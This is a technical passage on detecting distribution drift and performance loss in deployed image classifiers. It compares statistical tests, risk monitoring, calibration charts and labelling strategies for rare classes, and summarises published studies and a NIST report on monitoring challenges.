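If labels are available for the new images, a chi-squared test can compare class frequencies. Suppose the reference data contain 950 cars and 50 trucks, and a labelled window contains 170 cars and 30 trucks. Trucks make up 80 of all 1,200 vehicles, so the expected number in the window is 13.3 if the class frequencies have not changed. The test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all four counts, which gives 26.8, well above the 5% critical value of 3.84.

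The chi-squared test is much worse at detecting changes in rare classes. If helicopters appear in 5 of 1,000 reference images and 3 of 200 new ones, their share has tripled, but the statistic is only 2.5, too low for the test to signal drift. The test can use the model's predicted classes instead of labels, so nobody has to label the new images, but a change in the images can then alter the counts even if the true class frequencies stay the same.

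*Monitor shifts in operational data*, a tutorial for the DataEval toolkit, applies several of these tests to VOC 2012, a public collection of everyday photographs. It reduces each photograph to 128 numbers and compares 5,717 training images with 5,823 validation images. None of the four detectors finds drift, and the chi-squared test on the labels gives a p-value of 0.95. When the tutorial adds random noise to the validation images, all four detect drift.

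The tutorial then splits the validation images into five consecutive parts, with noise in the last three. All four detectors flagged the three noisy parts and neither of the clean ones. However, the domain classifier's result depended on its alarm threshold. It scored an AUC of 0.63 on the first clean part, where 0.5 means no difference. The tutorial set the threshold at 0.65 for this exercise but had used 0.55 for the full set of images, which would have caused a false alarm on that part.

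### Detection rates for simulated drift

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) was the starting point for many later tests on images. It compared combinations of statistical tests and ways of reducing each image to a few numbers, using altered test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). KS tests on the model's output probabilities worked best overall. With 1,000 new images, they detected 70% of the simulated shifts, compared with 54% for KS tests on raw pixels and 51% for a domain classifier.

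The table gives detection rates for the tests on outputs. Each rate is the average of 30 runs that cover both datasets and three proportions of affected images.

| Simulated shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Slight rotation, displacement and zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Strong rotation, displacement and zoom | 70% | 97% | 100% |
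| Fewer images of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |

The detection rates for slight noise are close to the 5% expected from false alarms alone. The loss of images from one class was also hard to detect, although output tests should be good at finding label shift. One reason is that some of these shifts were tiny, since removing a tenth of the images of one digit lowers its share only from 10% to about 9%.

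Detection also depended on the share of images altered. With a window of 100, output tests detected 64% of shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that scoring individual images may work better when only a few are altered.

### Model outputs compared with image features

Later work on medical images showed that tests on a model's outputs can miss changes that are obvious in the images. Roschewitz and colleagues compared KS tests on a model's outputs with MMD on embeddings from several encoders, the networks that turn images into embeddings. They used two collections of chest X-rays, one of mammograms and one of retinal photographs. They created drift by changing the mix of diseases, patients and scanners in the new data, and repeated each test 200 times.

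When the mix of mammogram scanners changed, the output test detected 25% of the changes with 250 examinations. MMD detected at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights. When the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients changed, the output test raised an alarm less than 5% of the time, no more often than it would by chance. The best encoders for this task were self-supervised, meaning they had learned from unlabeled images. They detected 85% of the changes on average with 250 images and all of them with 1,000.

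The pattern reversed when the frequency of a disease changed. Output tests did best, while MMD on embeddings detected less than half of the changes on average, even with 1,000 images. This makes sense because the model's outputs respond mainly to signs of the disease. A new scanner slightly alters the whole image, and therefore much of its embedding, but may barely change the estimated probability of disease. An increase in pneumonia cases changes that probability for many patients but has little effect on the rest of the embedding.

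For the same reason, the disease model's encoder, which had learned to represent features useful for diagnosis, was poor at detecting changes in the proportion of women. A self-supervised encoder trained on ordinary photographs worked better, and for some scanner changes it outperformed one trained on medical images. An operator can therefore start with a publicly available encoder instead of training one.

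Since nobody knows the type of drift in advance, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend running both tests with a Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 images, the combination detected nearly every type of shift they tried more than 80% of the time. Its false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5%, except on mammograms, where it was somewhat higher, which they attribute to the unequal class sizes in that dataset. Another possible cause is that each examination contributed four images. The MMD test kept these together when it shuffled the data, but a KS test that treats related images as independent raises too many false alarms.

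Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, ranked the methods differently using 130,486 retinal photographs. Their domain classifier outperformed both output tests and a version of MMD with a trainable kernel. When the new data contained only images of the lowest acceptable quality, a domain classifier trained on 1,000 images detected the change 47% of the time with 50 test images, 81% with 100 and always with 500. The MMD version detected it 42% of the time with 500. The MMD version used smaller images to save memory, but the domain classifier still reached 98% on images of that size.

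The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. Roschewitz and colleagues left out domain classifiers because these must be retrained for every window, and they used MMD with fixed encoders already trained on many images. Koch and colleagues needed 30,000 training images to detect a change to all-female patients, and even then detected it 79% of the time. Human experts cannot see a patient's sex in a retinal photograph. The number of images a detector needs therefore depends heavily on how visible the change is, and a figure from one kind of image may not apply to another.

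Koch and colleagues also found that shifts towards ethnic groups with few images in the reference data were easier to detect than a shift towards the largest group. This is encouraging for rare conditions, but the new data in these tests came entirely from one group. A rare group that grows from 1% to 3% of a window of new data would be much harder to detect.

### Identifying the type of drift

An alarm is more useful if the operator knows what kind of drift caused it. If only the class frequencies have changed, adjusting the model's probabilities may be enough, but the same adjustment can do harm after a change of scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore developed a procedure to distinguish label shift, covariate shift and mixtures of the two without labels for the new images:

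1. Run KS tests on the model's outputs and MMD on embeddings from a self-supervised encoder. Continue only if the combined test raises an alarm.
2. Estimate the new class frequencies from the model's outputs, then resample the reference data to match them.
3. Compare the embeddings again. If they no longer differ significantly, attribute the alarm to label shift.
4. If they still differ, covariate shift is present. Repeat the output tests to find out whether label shift is present too. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, the result is a mixture. Otherwise, it is covariate shift alone.

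For example, suppose trucks make up 5% of the vehicles in the reference data and an estimated 50% in the new data. The procedure draws a new reference sample in which half of the vehicles are trucks. This sample should resemble the new images if trucks and cars look the same as before, but resampling cannot remove a difference such as snow in the new images.

With 1,000 test images, the procedure correctly identified pure label shift 95% of the time. It identified pure scanner changes 89% of the time on average, with 500 images or 250 mammogram examinations. With 1,000 images, it identified 85% of mixtures, but accuracy varied between datasets. For mixtures with a scanner change, or with a change of source in the retinal dataset, it was 100% for retinal images, 79% for mammograms and 77% for chest X-rays. The paper's conclusion that 500 images are enough for over 80% accuracy on all shifts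 is therefore too optimistic for mixtures.

These results are consistent with the proof by Garg and colleagues that unlabelled data cannot reveal which type of drift has occurred, because the test can rule out label shift alone but cannot confirm it. In the earlier example of blurred oblongs, a rise in their share fitted label shift and covariate shift equally well. Embeddings provide more evidence because label shift has to change all the features in a consistent way. If no mixture of the old trucks and cars can reproduce the new images, label shift alone cannot explain them. But a covariate shift that resembles a change in class frequencies would pass step 3, and so would a difference too small to detect in the window.

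Step 4 has a related weakness, because the class frequencies in step 2 are only estimates. If haze inflates the estimated share of helicopters, as in the earlier example, resampling can remove the difference in outputs, and the procedure then reports a mixture even though the class frequencies never changed. The procedure also has no category for a new class. A change in the correct labels alone never triggers step 1, because the images stay the same.

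### Aerial scenes and scores for single images

Almansour and Tonguz tested drift detectors on aerial images in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained three networks to classify scenes from RESISC45, a public dataset, and used two other datasets, AID and UCMerced, as the operational data. Each comparison included only the classes that both datasets share, so there are two baselines, one for each operational dataset.

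| Test images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC45, classes shared with AID | 97.47% | 97.68% | 97.89% |
| AID | 88.21% | 90.98% | 93.34% |
| RESISC45, classes shared with UCMerced | 98.21% | 98.42% | 98.84% |
| UCMerced | 84.37% | 88.16% | 91.47% |

ResNet-18, the smallest of the three models, was almost 14 points less accurate on UCMerced than on RESISC45. The study then ran detectors from two free software libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on windows of 16, 32 and 64 UCMerced images. Detection rates generally rose with window size. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest gap, did consistently well, even with 16 images. NannyML's detector based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of difference between distributions, did poorly with small windows.

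These detection rates count only windows of shifted images. A detector that raised an alarm on every window would score 100%, so the rates mean little without the false-alarm rates. The datasets are also fairly easy to tell apart, because they differ in geography and in how they were acquired. The study therefore does not show whether 16 images are enough to detect a smaller change, such as the change in a single region over one month.

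Out-of-distribution detection instead scores a single image by how much it differs from the training data. The simplest method treats a low value for the model's highest class probability as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the image's embedding is from those of the training classes, adjusting for how widely each feature varies. A third option in DataEval is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, and the errors show which part of the image is unusual.

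In the test with ResNet-18 and UCMerced, six such methods had an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.71 to 0.77 at separating UCMerced images from RESISC45 images. Catching 95% of the UCMerced images would also set off alarms on 83% to 88% of the familiar RESISC45 images, which would make the scores almost useless as a filter. ResNet-18 still classified 84% of the UCMerced images correctly, so even a method that separated the two datasets perfectly would mostly flag images that the model classifies correctly.

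Drift detectors can work much better on windows than on single images because averaging reduces the variation in scores. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 means that the mean scores for old and new images are about 0.95 standard deviations apart. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test on single scores detects only about a quarter of the new images. The average of 16 independent scores varies only a quarter as much, so the operator can lower the threshold without raising the false-alarm rate. The test would then detect about 98% of windows that consist entirely of new images.

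Single-image scores are still needed to detect rare objects. One excavator in a window of 1,000 vehicles hardly changes any average, but its own score may be extreme. Window tests are needed too because, as Koch and colleagues point out, outlier scores cannot reveal a shift towards a group that the reference data already contain. If 5% of the training images show snow and now all the new images do, each new image resembles some of the training images, so the change is visible only across the whole window.

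The two approaches also differ in delay. On a graphics processor, the single-image methods took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image. Almansour and Tonguz measured the computing time of the window tests but left out the time needed to fill a window, because it depends on the camera. A drone that takes one usable picture every two seconds needs over two minutes to fill a window of 64. If drift begins halfway through a window, the detector may miss it until the next one is full.

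### False alarms from repeated testing

A monitoring system that runs an independent test every hour with a false-alarm rate of 5% will raise more than one false alarm a day on average. To limit false alarms to one in 30 days, the operator would need a significance level of 1/720, or 0.14%. In the brightness example with 32 features, this raises the critical gap from 0.147 to about 0.18. A gap of 0.25 would still raise an alarm, but smaller changes would go undetected for longer.

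The calculation is harder if windows overlap. Some systems test after every new image, so two consecutive windows of 200 share 199 images. If the first raises no alarm, the second is unlikely to. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, show that a fixed threshold then gives a false-alarm rate that is relatively high soon after the first full window and lower later. The average time between false alarms can be far longer than the operator intended, which means the threshold is stricter than necessary and real drift takes longer to detect. They instead simulate many streams from the reference data and choose the threshold for each test so that the probability of a false alarm stays constant.

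Simple rules of thumb can do much worse. The population stability index (PSI), common in credit scoring, divides a feature into bins and compares the share of data in each:

PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q/p)

Here p is a bin's share of the old data, q is its share of the new data, and the sum runs over all bins. Many companies treat a PSI above 0.2 as drift, whatever the sample size. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/n for a window of n records, or 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200.

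Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran daily drift tests for 30 simulated days on census records with 14 features and no drift. PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two days with 200. KS tests raised false alarms on an average of fewer than 0.5 of the 30 days.

Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. If the features are independent, fourteen uncorrected tests at the 5% level should produce at least one false alarm on about half of all days, so the software may have applied a correction in both cases. The PSI result is more reliable because it can be predicted from the formula.

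Drift detectors can be compared fairly only at similar false-alarm rates. *What Changed?* (2026) therefore tried to adjust each detector until it raised no alarms on simulated data without drift. Several of the detectors monitor a model's errors and so need correct labels. Two of these, DDM and EDDM, raised false alarms at every setting tried. A third, Page–Hinkley, stopped raising them only at a threshold where it missed every drift in one set of test data. A high detection rate in a published comparison can therefore mean that the detector was too sensitive.

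Scoring rules also affect the result. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as a true detection if it comes within a maximum delay after the drift begins, and ignores repeated alarms in that period. This is reasonable, since an operator needs only one warning. But if the period covers 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector that raises alarms at random would still be credited with detecting 64% of drifts.

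### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

Even a correct alarm shows only that the data have changed. The brightness test compares two sets of images but does not measure whether the vehicle detector still finds trucks in the darker ones. The KS statistic would be 0.25 whether the detector was unaffected by brightness or made twice as many errors.

Rabanser and colleagues found two clear examples of harmless drift. COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. When the old data showed the objects from one half of the angles and the new data showed them from the other half, the tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also detected a difference in MNIST's standard split into training and test images, which researchers had assumed to be random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The p-value for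 this difference was below one in a billion, but it had no noticeable effect on accuracy.

A very small p-value can simply reflect a large sample. With 10,000 old and 10,000 new images, a gap of 0.02 between their brightness distributions is statistically significant. To avoid alarms over such small changes, one of DataEval's detectors calculates significance as if a window never contained more than 75 images, so the average has to move by about 0.2 standard deviations to raise an alarm. However, the size of a change does not reliably indicate whether it is harmful.

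DataEval also has a detector that monitors the model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its class probabilities:

H = −Σ p(k) · ln p(k)

Entropy is zero if the model assigns all the probability to one class and highest if it assigns every class the same probability. This detector raises no alarm when a change in lighting doesn't make the model less certain, so it avoids some alarms over harmless changes. However, it misses drift that makes the model confidently wrong, as reportedly happened in the Air Force test.

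Other output tests can fail too, because errors may cancel out. Suppose a model correctly labels 100 of 1,000 vehicles as trucks. After a change of camera, it misses 50 of the trucks and mistakes 50 cars for trucks, with the same confidence as before. Recall has halved, but the distribution of outputs is unchanged. If only the correct labels change, as with the mapping agency's new rule for pickups, the images and outputs stay the same, so no test can detect the change without new labels.

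DataEval's tutorial nevertheless advises that a model "should be retrained" when a test detects drift. That advice is too strong, because some drift is harmless. In the COVID-19 X-ray study described earlier, for example, an alarm came while the network's average AUC barely changed. Monitoring errors directly gives better evidence of harm but does not reveal the cause. In *What Changed?*, error-based detectors also raised alarms under pure covariate shift, which the paper counts as a wrong signal to retrain. But if an image model has seen little fog, retraining it on foggy images may be the right response.

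Frequent harmless alarms can cause alert fatigue. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies of monitoring, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) describe this as one of the main problems that practitioners report. They recommend combining statistical alarms with information about the wider system. In their example, a website suddenly records fewer visits from young users. The company should wait if the cause is a temporary advertising campaign aimed at older people, retrain its model if it is a competitor's sale, and repair the data pipeline if that is faulty, but the drift detector gives the same alarm in all three cases.

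The operator of the vehicle detector has a similar choice after the brightness alarm. The operator can check the date and inspect the lens to see whether shorter days or dirt could explain the darker images. But someone has to label at least some of those images to find out whether the detector now misses more trucks.

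## Checking accuracy in use when labels are scarce and classes are rare

An operator who has labelled some recent images still has to decide whether the model has worsened enough to matter. A few extra errors can be due to chance, and a small real loss may not justify retraining. Several methods estimate a model's error rate in use from few or no labels, but most of them work much better for the overall error rate than for the error rate on a rare class.

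### Sequential risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, define harmful drift by its effect on the model. The operator chooses a loss, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance ε. Drift is harmful if

R_op > R_ref + ε

where R_ref is the expected loss under the original conditions and R_op is the expected loss in operation. Any other drift counts as harmless, even if the images look very different.

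The same type of drift can be harmful or harmless. In one simulation, a classifier separates two overlapping classes, the rarer of which makes up 25% of the original data. A formula gives an error rate of 33% on the rarer class and 6% on the other, or 13% overall. If the rarer class grows to 75% of the data, the overall error rate doubles to 26%. If a rise of up to five percentage points in the overall error rate is tolerable, growth to about 44% is harmless. If the rarer class shrinks to 10%, the overall error rate falls to 9%.

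The operator doesn't know either risk exactly, so the method compares two bounds. The first is an upper bound U on the original risk, calculated once from labelled images that were not used for training. The second is a lower bound L_t on the risk in operation, recalculated as new labels arrive. An alarm follows when

L_t > U + ε

An ordinary confidence bound is unsuitable for L_t because checking it repeatedly raises the false-alarm rate, as it does for drift detectors. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. If the drift is harmless, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses. The guarantee requires independent examples and a loss with a fixed maximum, but no assumption about the type of drift.

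This protection against false alarms makes the method less sensitive. In the simulation, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate with 1,000 reference examples. With a tolerance of five points, the error rate in operation therefore has to rise about 7.5 points above the measured rate before an alarm becomes likely. Increases between 5 and 7.5 points exceed the operator's tolerance but will usually go undetected, no matter how many new labels arrive. A larger reference set narrows this gap.

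Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested the method on altered images. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and set the tolerance to ten points. Of three alterations, only moving the digits within the image consistently harmed the network, although people would probably consider it milder than the other two, motion blur and a zigzag line across the digit. In a second test, a network gave each photograph a set of possible labels designed to include the correct one at least 90% of the time. Only the densest of three levels of artificial fog consistently lowered that share by more than five points.

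When conditions keep changing, the method monitors the running risk, which is the average risk since monitoring began. A long period of good performance can therefore delay the alarm. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% on its first 10,000 labelled images and 25% afterwards. With a tolerance of five points, the running risk doesn't exceed the 10% threshold until another 3,333 images have arrived, and the alarm comes even later.

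One remedy is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any of them does. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ observations. This guarantee is much weaker, because a δ of 5% ensures an average of only 20 labelled images before a false alarm. To ensure 10,000, the operator would have to set δ to 0.01%. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, propose another sequential test that controls false alarms and looks for violations at the current moment instead of in the long-run average.

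More harmful drift is easier to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows, for a related method, that the expected detection delay is shorter when the loss has increased more.

### Adding predicted labels to true ones

Operators usually have far more images than labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label the remaining images and a few true labels to correct its mistakes. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

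R̂ = D_unlabelled + E_labelled − D_labelled

- D_unlabelled is the share of unlabelled images on which the two models disagree.
- E_labelled is the monitored model's error rate on the images that people have labelled.
- D_labelled is the share of those labelled images on which the two models disagree.

Suppose a second model disagrees with the monitored model on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled images. On 100 labelled images, the monitored model makes 15 errors, but the two models disagree on only 11. The disagreement rate is therefore four percentage points below the error rate on the labelled images, and adding this difference to 12% gives a corrected error-rate estimate of 16%.

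The correction works on average even if the second model is poor, but a better model makes the estimate more precise. If the second model misses six of the 15 errors and disagrees with two correct answers, the standard error falls from 3.6 points with the 100 labels alone to 2.9 points, about what 149 true labels would give. The full method multiplies both disagreement terms by a weight, which it lowers when the second model's labels have recently been unhelpful.

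Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in the same comparison of bounds, with the same type of guarantee against false alarms. They call the guarantee assumption-free because it doesn't depend on the second model's quality or the type of drift, but it does require the labelled images to be a random sample from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones.

In an image test, a network classified small photographs as noise was gradually added. Each time step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled photographs. The running risk exceeded the tolerance at step 600. Monitoring with true labels alone raised an alarm at about step 800, and adding predicted labels brought this forward to about step 760. The improvement is useful but modest, since 2,400 predicted labels after step 600 reduced the number of true labels needed by about 40. When the monitored network supplied the predicted labels itself,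 with a loss based on its confidence, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790.

A test with a language model gave a similar result. After the questions became harder, the running risk exceeded the tolerance at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with true labels alone and step 500 with predicted ones. Stronger models produced better labels and earlier alarms. In both tests, Zhang and colleagues allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which is high for a system that people must trust. A stricter limit would delay the alarms.

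The image test also included a method that uses no true labels, and it raised no alarm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues) describes another, which replaces the true errors with the predictions of a model trained to estimate them. Zhang and colleagues object that methods without labels depend on assumptions about calibration that are hard to check. Developers who have some true labels can use the original form of risk monitoring through MAPIE, an open-source library.

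### Monitoring calibration

An operator who relies on a model's probabilities may want to know when they become wrong, even if the predicted classes are still mostly right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) adapts the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from industrial quality control, to detect this change.

For each image, the chart compares two explanations of the outcome. Under the first, the model's probability p is correct. Under the second, the correct probability is

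g(p) = δ·p^γ / (δ·p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The operator chooses δ and γ to represent the change to detect. Here δ is not a limit on false alarms but a factor that multiplies the odds, and γ makes the probabilities more or less extreme. After each outcome, the chart adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, W_t, to the previous total and replaces any negative total with zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t)

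Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that an image shows a vehicle, and the operator wants to detect overconfidence with δ = 1 and γ = ½. Under the second explanation, the probability is 75%. If the image does show a vehicle, the total falls by ln(0.90/0.75), or 0.18. If it doesn't, the total rises by ln(0.25/0.10), or 0.92. When 90% of such answers are correct, the total tends to fall back to zero. When only 75% are correct, it rises by 0.09 per image on average until it crosses the alarm threshold.

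Franck and colleagues tested the chart on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained a network to distinguish vehicles from animals but left out all aeroplanes and birds, so that these would be unfamiliar varieties of known classes. They recalibrated the network's outputs before monitoring began, which was important because raw outputs can be badly miscalibrated. For a network trained on all ten classes, a raw score of 99% for "vehicle" corresponded to a recalibrated probability of about 66%.

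The chart raised no alarm during the first 3,500 images, none of which showed an aeroplane or a bird. From image 3,501, half of them did, and the alarm came at image 3,533. The response was fast, but the change was abrupt and very large. In the example with 90% confidence, if the model is right about only half of the unfamiliar objects, they would have to make up about one image in six before the total tended to rise. A small share of unfamiliar objects could therefore go undetected for a long time, and Franck and colleagues also expect slower alarms when new objects appear only occasionally.

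Detection also depends on which change a chart is designed to detect. Only two of four charts run on the same images detected the loss of calibration. Running several charts together protects against a wrong choice but raises the false-alarm rate. The method also needs the true outcome for every image it monitors. A factory that inspects every part later will have these outcomes, but a drone operator usually won't.

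### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, describe a software tool that uses this relation to estimate performance without labels. They consider the estimates reliable when the probabilities are well calibrated and the sample is large.

Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence fails when drift makes the model wrong but leaves it confident. In the Air Force target-recognition test, this method would have estimated an accuracy of about 90%, but the reported accuracy was about 25%. A larger sample would not have helped, because the error was in the confidence scores. Calibrating the model on the original data does not prevent the problem, because drift can make that calibration inaccurate.

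When a class is rare, estimates of its recall are especially sensitive to small errors in the model's predicted probabilities. Suppose a model labels 100 vehicles "truck", each with a probability of 90%, and 900 vehicles "car", each with a 2% probability of being a truck. We would expect 90 trucks in the first group and 18 in the second, which gives an estimated recall of 83%. If 5% of the second group are really trucks, three points more than predicted, the model has missed 45 trucks and its recall is 67%.

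Other ways of estimating performance without labels also fail when their assumptions are wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests two of them on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. Importance weighting assumes that the mix of customers has changed. Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones and keeps the old labels, which is appropriate if a fault has changed the records but not the customers. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score.

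| What changed | Assuming no loss | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault recorded zero activity for half of the customers | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the change it assumes, but for the other change or the mixture, it did worse than assuming that performance had stayed the same. As with the blurred vehicles in the earlier example, choosing the right method requires outside information, such as a record of faults.

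Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several monitors and auditing the model if any of them raises an alarm. This makes a loss of accuracy less likely to go unnoticed, but also causes more false alarms.

### Why losses on rare classes escape notice

A class that makes up 1% of images is absent from about 53% of random windows of 64 images, since 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53. Those windows provide no direct evidence of the model's accuracy on that class.

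Even when the rare class does appear, a large drop in its recall can barely change the overall error rate. In the earlier example with missile launchers, if recall for that class fell from 0.90 to zero, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.9 percentage points. Risk monitoring with a tolerance of five points would raise no alarm, which is correct under the loss the operator chose, because that loss counts every image equally.

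The operator can instead monitor the recall of the rare class alone, but this requires enough labelled examples of it. If the original recall p₀ is known, the number needed to detect a fall to p₁ is approximately

n = [1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The two constants correspond to a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The table gives the number of examples needed and the number of random images people would have to label to find them.

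| Fall in recall | Labelled examples | Random images, class share 10% | Class share 1% | Class share 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 253 | 2,530 | 25,300 | 253,000 |
| 0.90 to 0.80 | 69 | 690 | 6,900 | 69,000 |
| 0.90 to 0.70 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

A team that labels 200 random images a day would need about five weeks to detect a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 in a class that makes up 1% of the images. Some classes are much rarer. The xView data described earlier contain about 3,800 small cars for every helicopter, so finding 69 helicopters by random labelling would mean labelling about 265,000 small cars as well.

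These numbers are too low for two reasons. First, they are calculated as if the original recall were known exactly, but for a rare class it usually comes from a small test set. If both recalls are estimated from samples of equal size, each sample needs about 157 examples. Second, they apply to one test of one class. Testing all 60 xView classes with a Bonferroni correction raises the requirement from 69 to 164 examples per class, and repeated checks over time would raise it further.

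### Choosing which images to label

Labelling only the images that the model assigns to the rare class collects examples of that class much faster, but it can't find the examples the model misses. The table shows an invented case with 100,000 images, of which 1,000 contain a missile launcher.

| | Original conditions | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Images that the model flags | 1,100 | 550 |
| Launchers among them | 900 | 450 |
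| Precision | 82% | 82% |
| Recall | 90% | 45% |

A team that labels only the flagged images would measure the same precision in both columns and not see that recall had halved. The team could not infer this from the drop in flagged images either, because their number would also halve if there were half as many launchers.

Labelling only the images the model is least certain about can create the opposite bias. If a model is right on 95% of all images but on only 70% of the tenth it is least certain about, the team would measure an error rate of 30% instead of 5%.

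To avoid these biases, the team can also label a random sample of the unflagged images and weight the results to represent all of them. If it labels every flagged image and 2,000 unflagged ones, each launcher found in the unflagged sample represents about 50 that the model missed. The team should expect to find two such launchers under the original conditions and 11 in the new environment, which is a clear difference. In the new environment, this takes only 2,550 labels in total.

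Smaller losses remain hard to detect. If recall falls to 0.80, the sample should contain four missed launchers instead of two. A test based on the number of misses, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%, would detect the fall only 37% of the time.

The team can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily from the unflagged images that the model rates as relatively likely to contain a launcher. This works well if most missed launchers are near the decision threshold, but badly if drift makes the model confident that launchers are trucks, because the missed launchers are then among the images the team samples least. The sampling weights still make the estimate correct on average, but one launcher more or less in the sample can change it a lot.

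In risk monitoring, the guarantee of Zhang and colleagues depends on random sampling, so it does not hold for targeted labels unless they are weighted. Weighting may make a single error count 50 times, which widens the bounds and delays alarms. A small random sample is therefore worth keeping even when most labelling effort goes to suspected rare objects.

### Drift detectors for imbalanced data

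Many drift detectors monitor a classifier's overall error rate as labelled examples arrive. Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Concept Drift Detection from Multi-Class Imbalanced Data Streams*, point out that common classes dominate such statistics, so these detectors can miss a change in a rare class. They consider the hardest case to be when only some classes drift while the class frequencies also change, so that a rare class may become common. One of their examples is target detection, where camouflage may change a few kinds of target.

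An earlier detector, DDM-OCI, monitors the recall of each class separately. A simple way to do this is to update an estimate after each labelled example of the class:

new recall = a · old recall + (1 − a) · (1 if the model was correct, otherwise 0)

A larger a makes the recall estimate more precise but slower to reflect changes. With a true recall of 0.90 and a = 0.9, the estimate depends mostly on the last ten or so examples of the class, and its standard deviation is about seven percentage points, so a drop to 0.80 would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. With a = 0.99, the standard deviation is about two points, but the estimate depends on roughly the last 100 examples. If the class makes up 1% of the data, collecting those examples takes about 10,000 images.

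PerfSim, another detector, monitors the whole confusion matrix for changes, so it can reveal that the model has begun to mistake launchers for trucks. With many classes, though, each entry in the matrix has even fewer examples.

Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and keeps learning as the data change. Its training loss gives rare classes more weight, and it tracks reconstruction error separately for each class, so an alarm also identifies the class that changed. Korycki and Krawczyk report high detection rates for drift in rare classes, including drift that affects only one class. Their method may get more information from each example than a count of right and wrong answers does, but it gets none about a rare class from windows in which that class doesn't appear.

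Better drift detection doesn't always lead to a better model. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) compared models that adapt as new data arrive. In one comparison with a class ratio of 1 to 9, models that corrected only for class imbalance had the best recall after the drift, ahead of models that also responded to alarms from drift detectors. This happened even though concept drift was the most harmful type of drift in the study. False alarms hurt performance, perhaps because a model that restarts after one loses what it had learned from a few rare examples. The study doesn't show whether the result would hold at more extreme ratios.

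### Monitoring in practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined the obstacles to monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which it released on 9 March 2026 according to NIST's *New Report*. The report draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The participants included about 200 experts from companies and universities, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies.

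Rao and colleagues list detecting drift and falling performance among the main barriers to checking whether a system still works as intended. Another is the shortage of reliable true labels, which often arrive late, cost too much or never become available. Participants also asked how to set a baseline and how large a deviation should trigger a response. In risk monitoring, these are R_ref and ε, so an organisation that hasn't chosen them can't use the method even if it has enough labels.

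Some of the barriers are organisational. Participants described high costs, a shortage of qualified staff and weak incentives to report incidents. They also lacked trusted standards for choosing what to measure and how. Rao and colleagues note that what to monitor depends largely on a system's purpose, which makes general standards harder to write.

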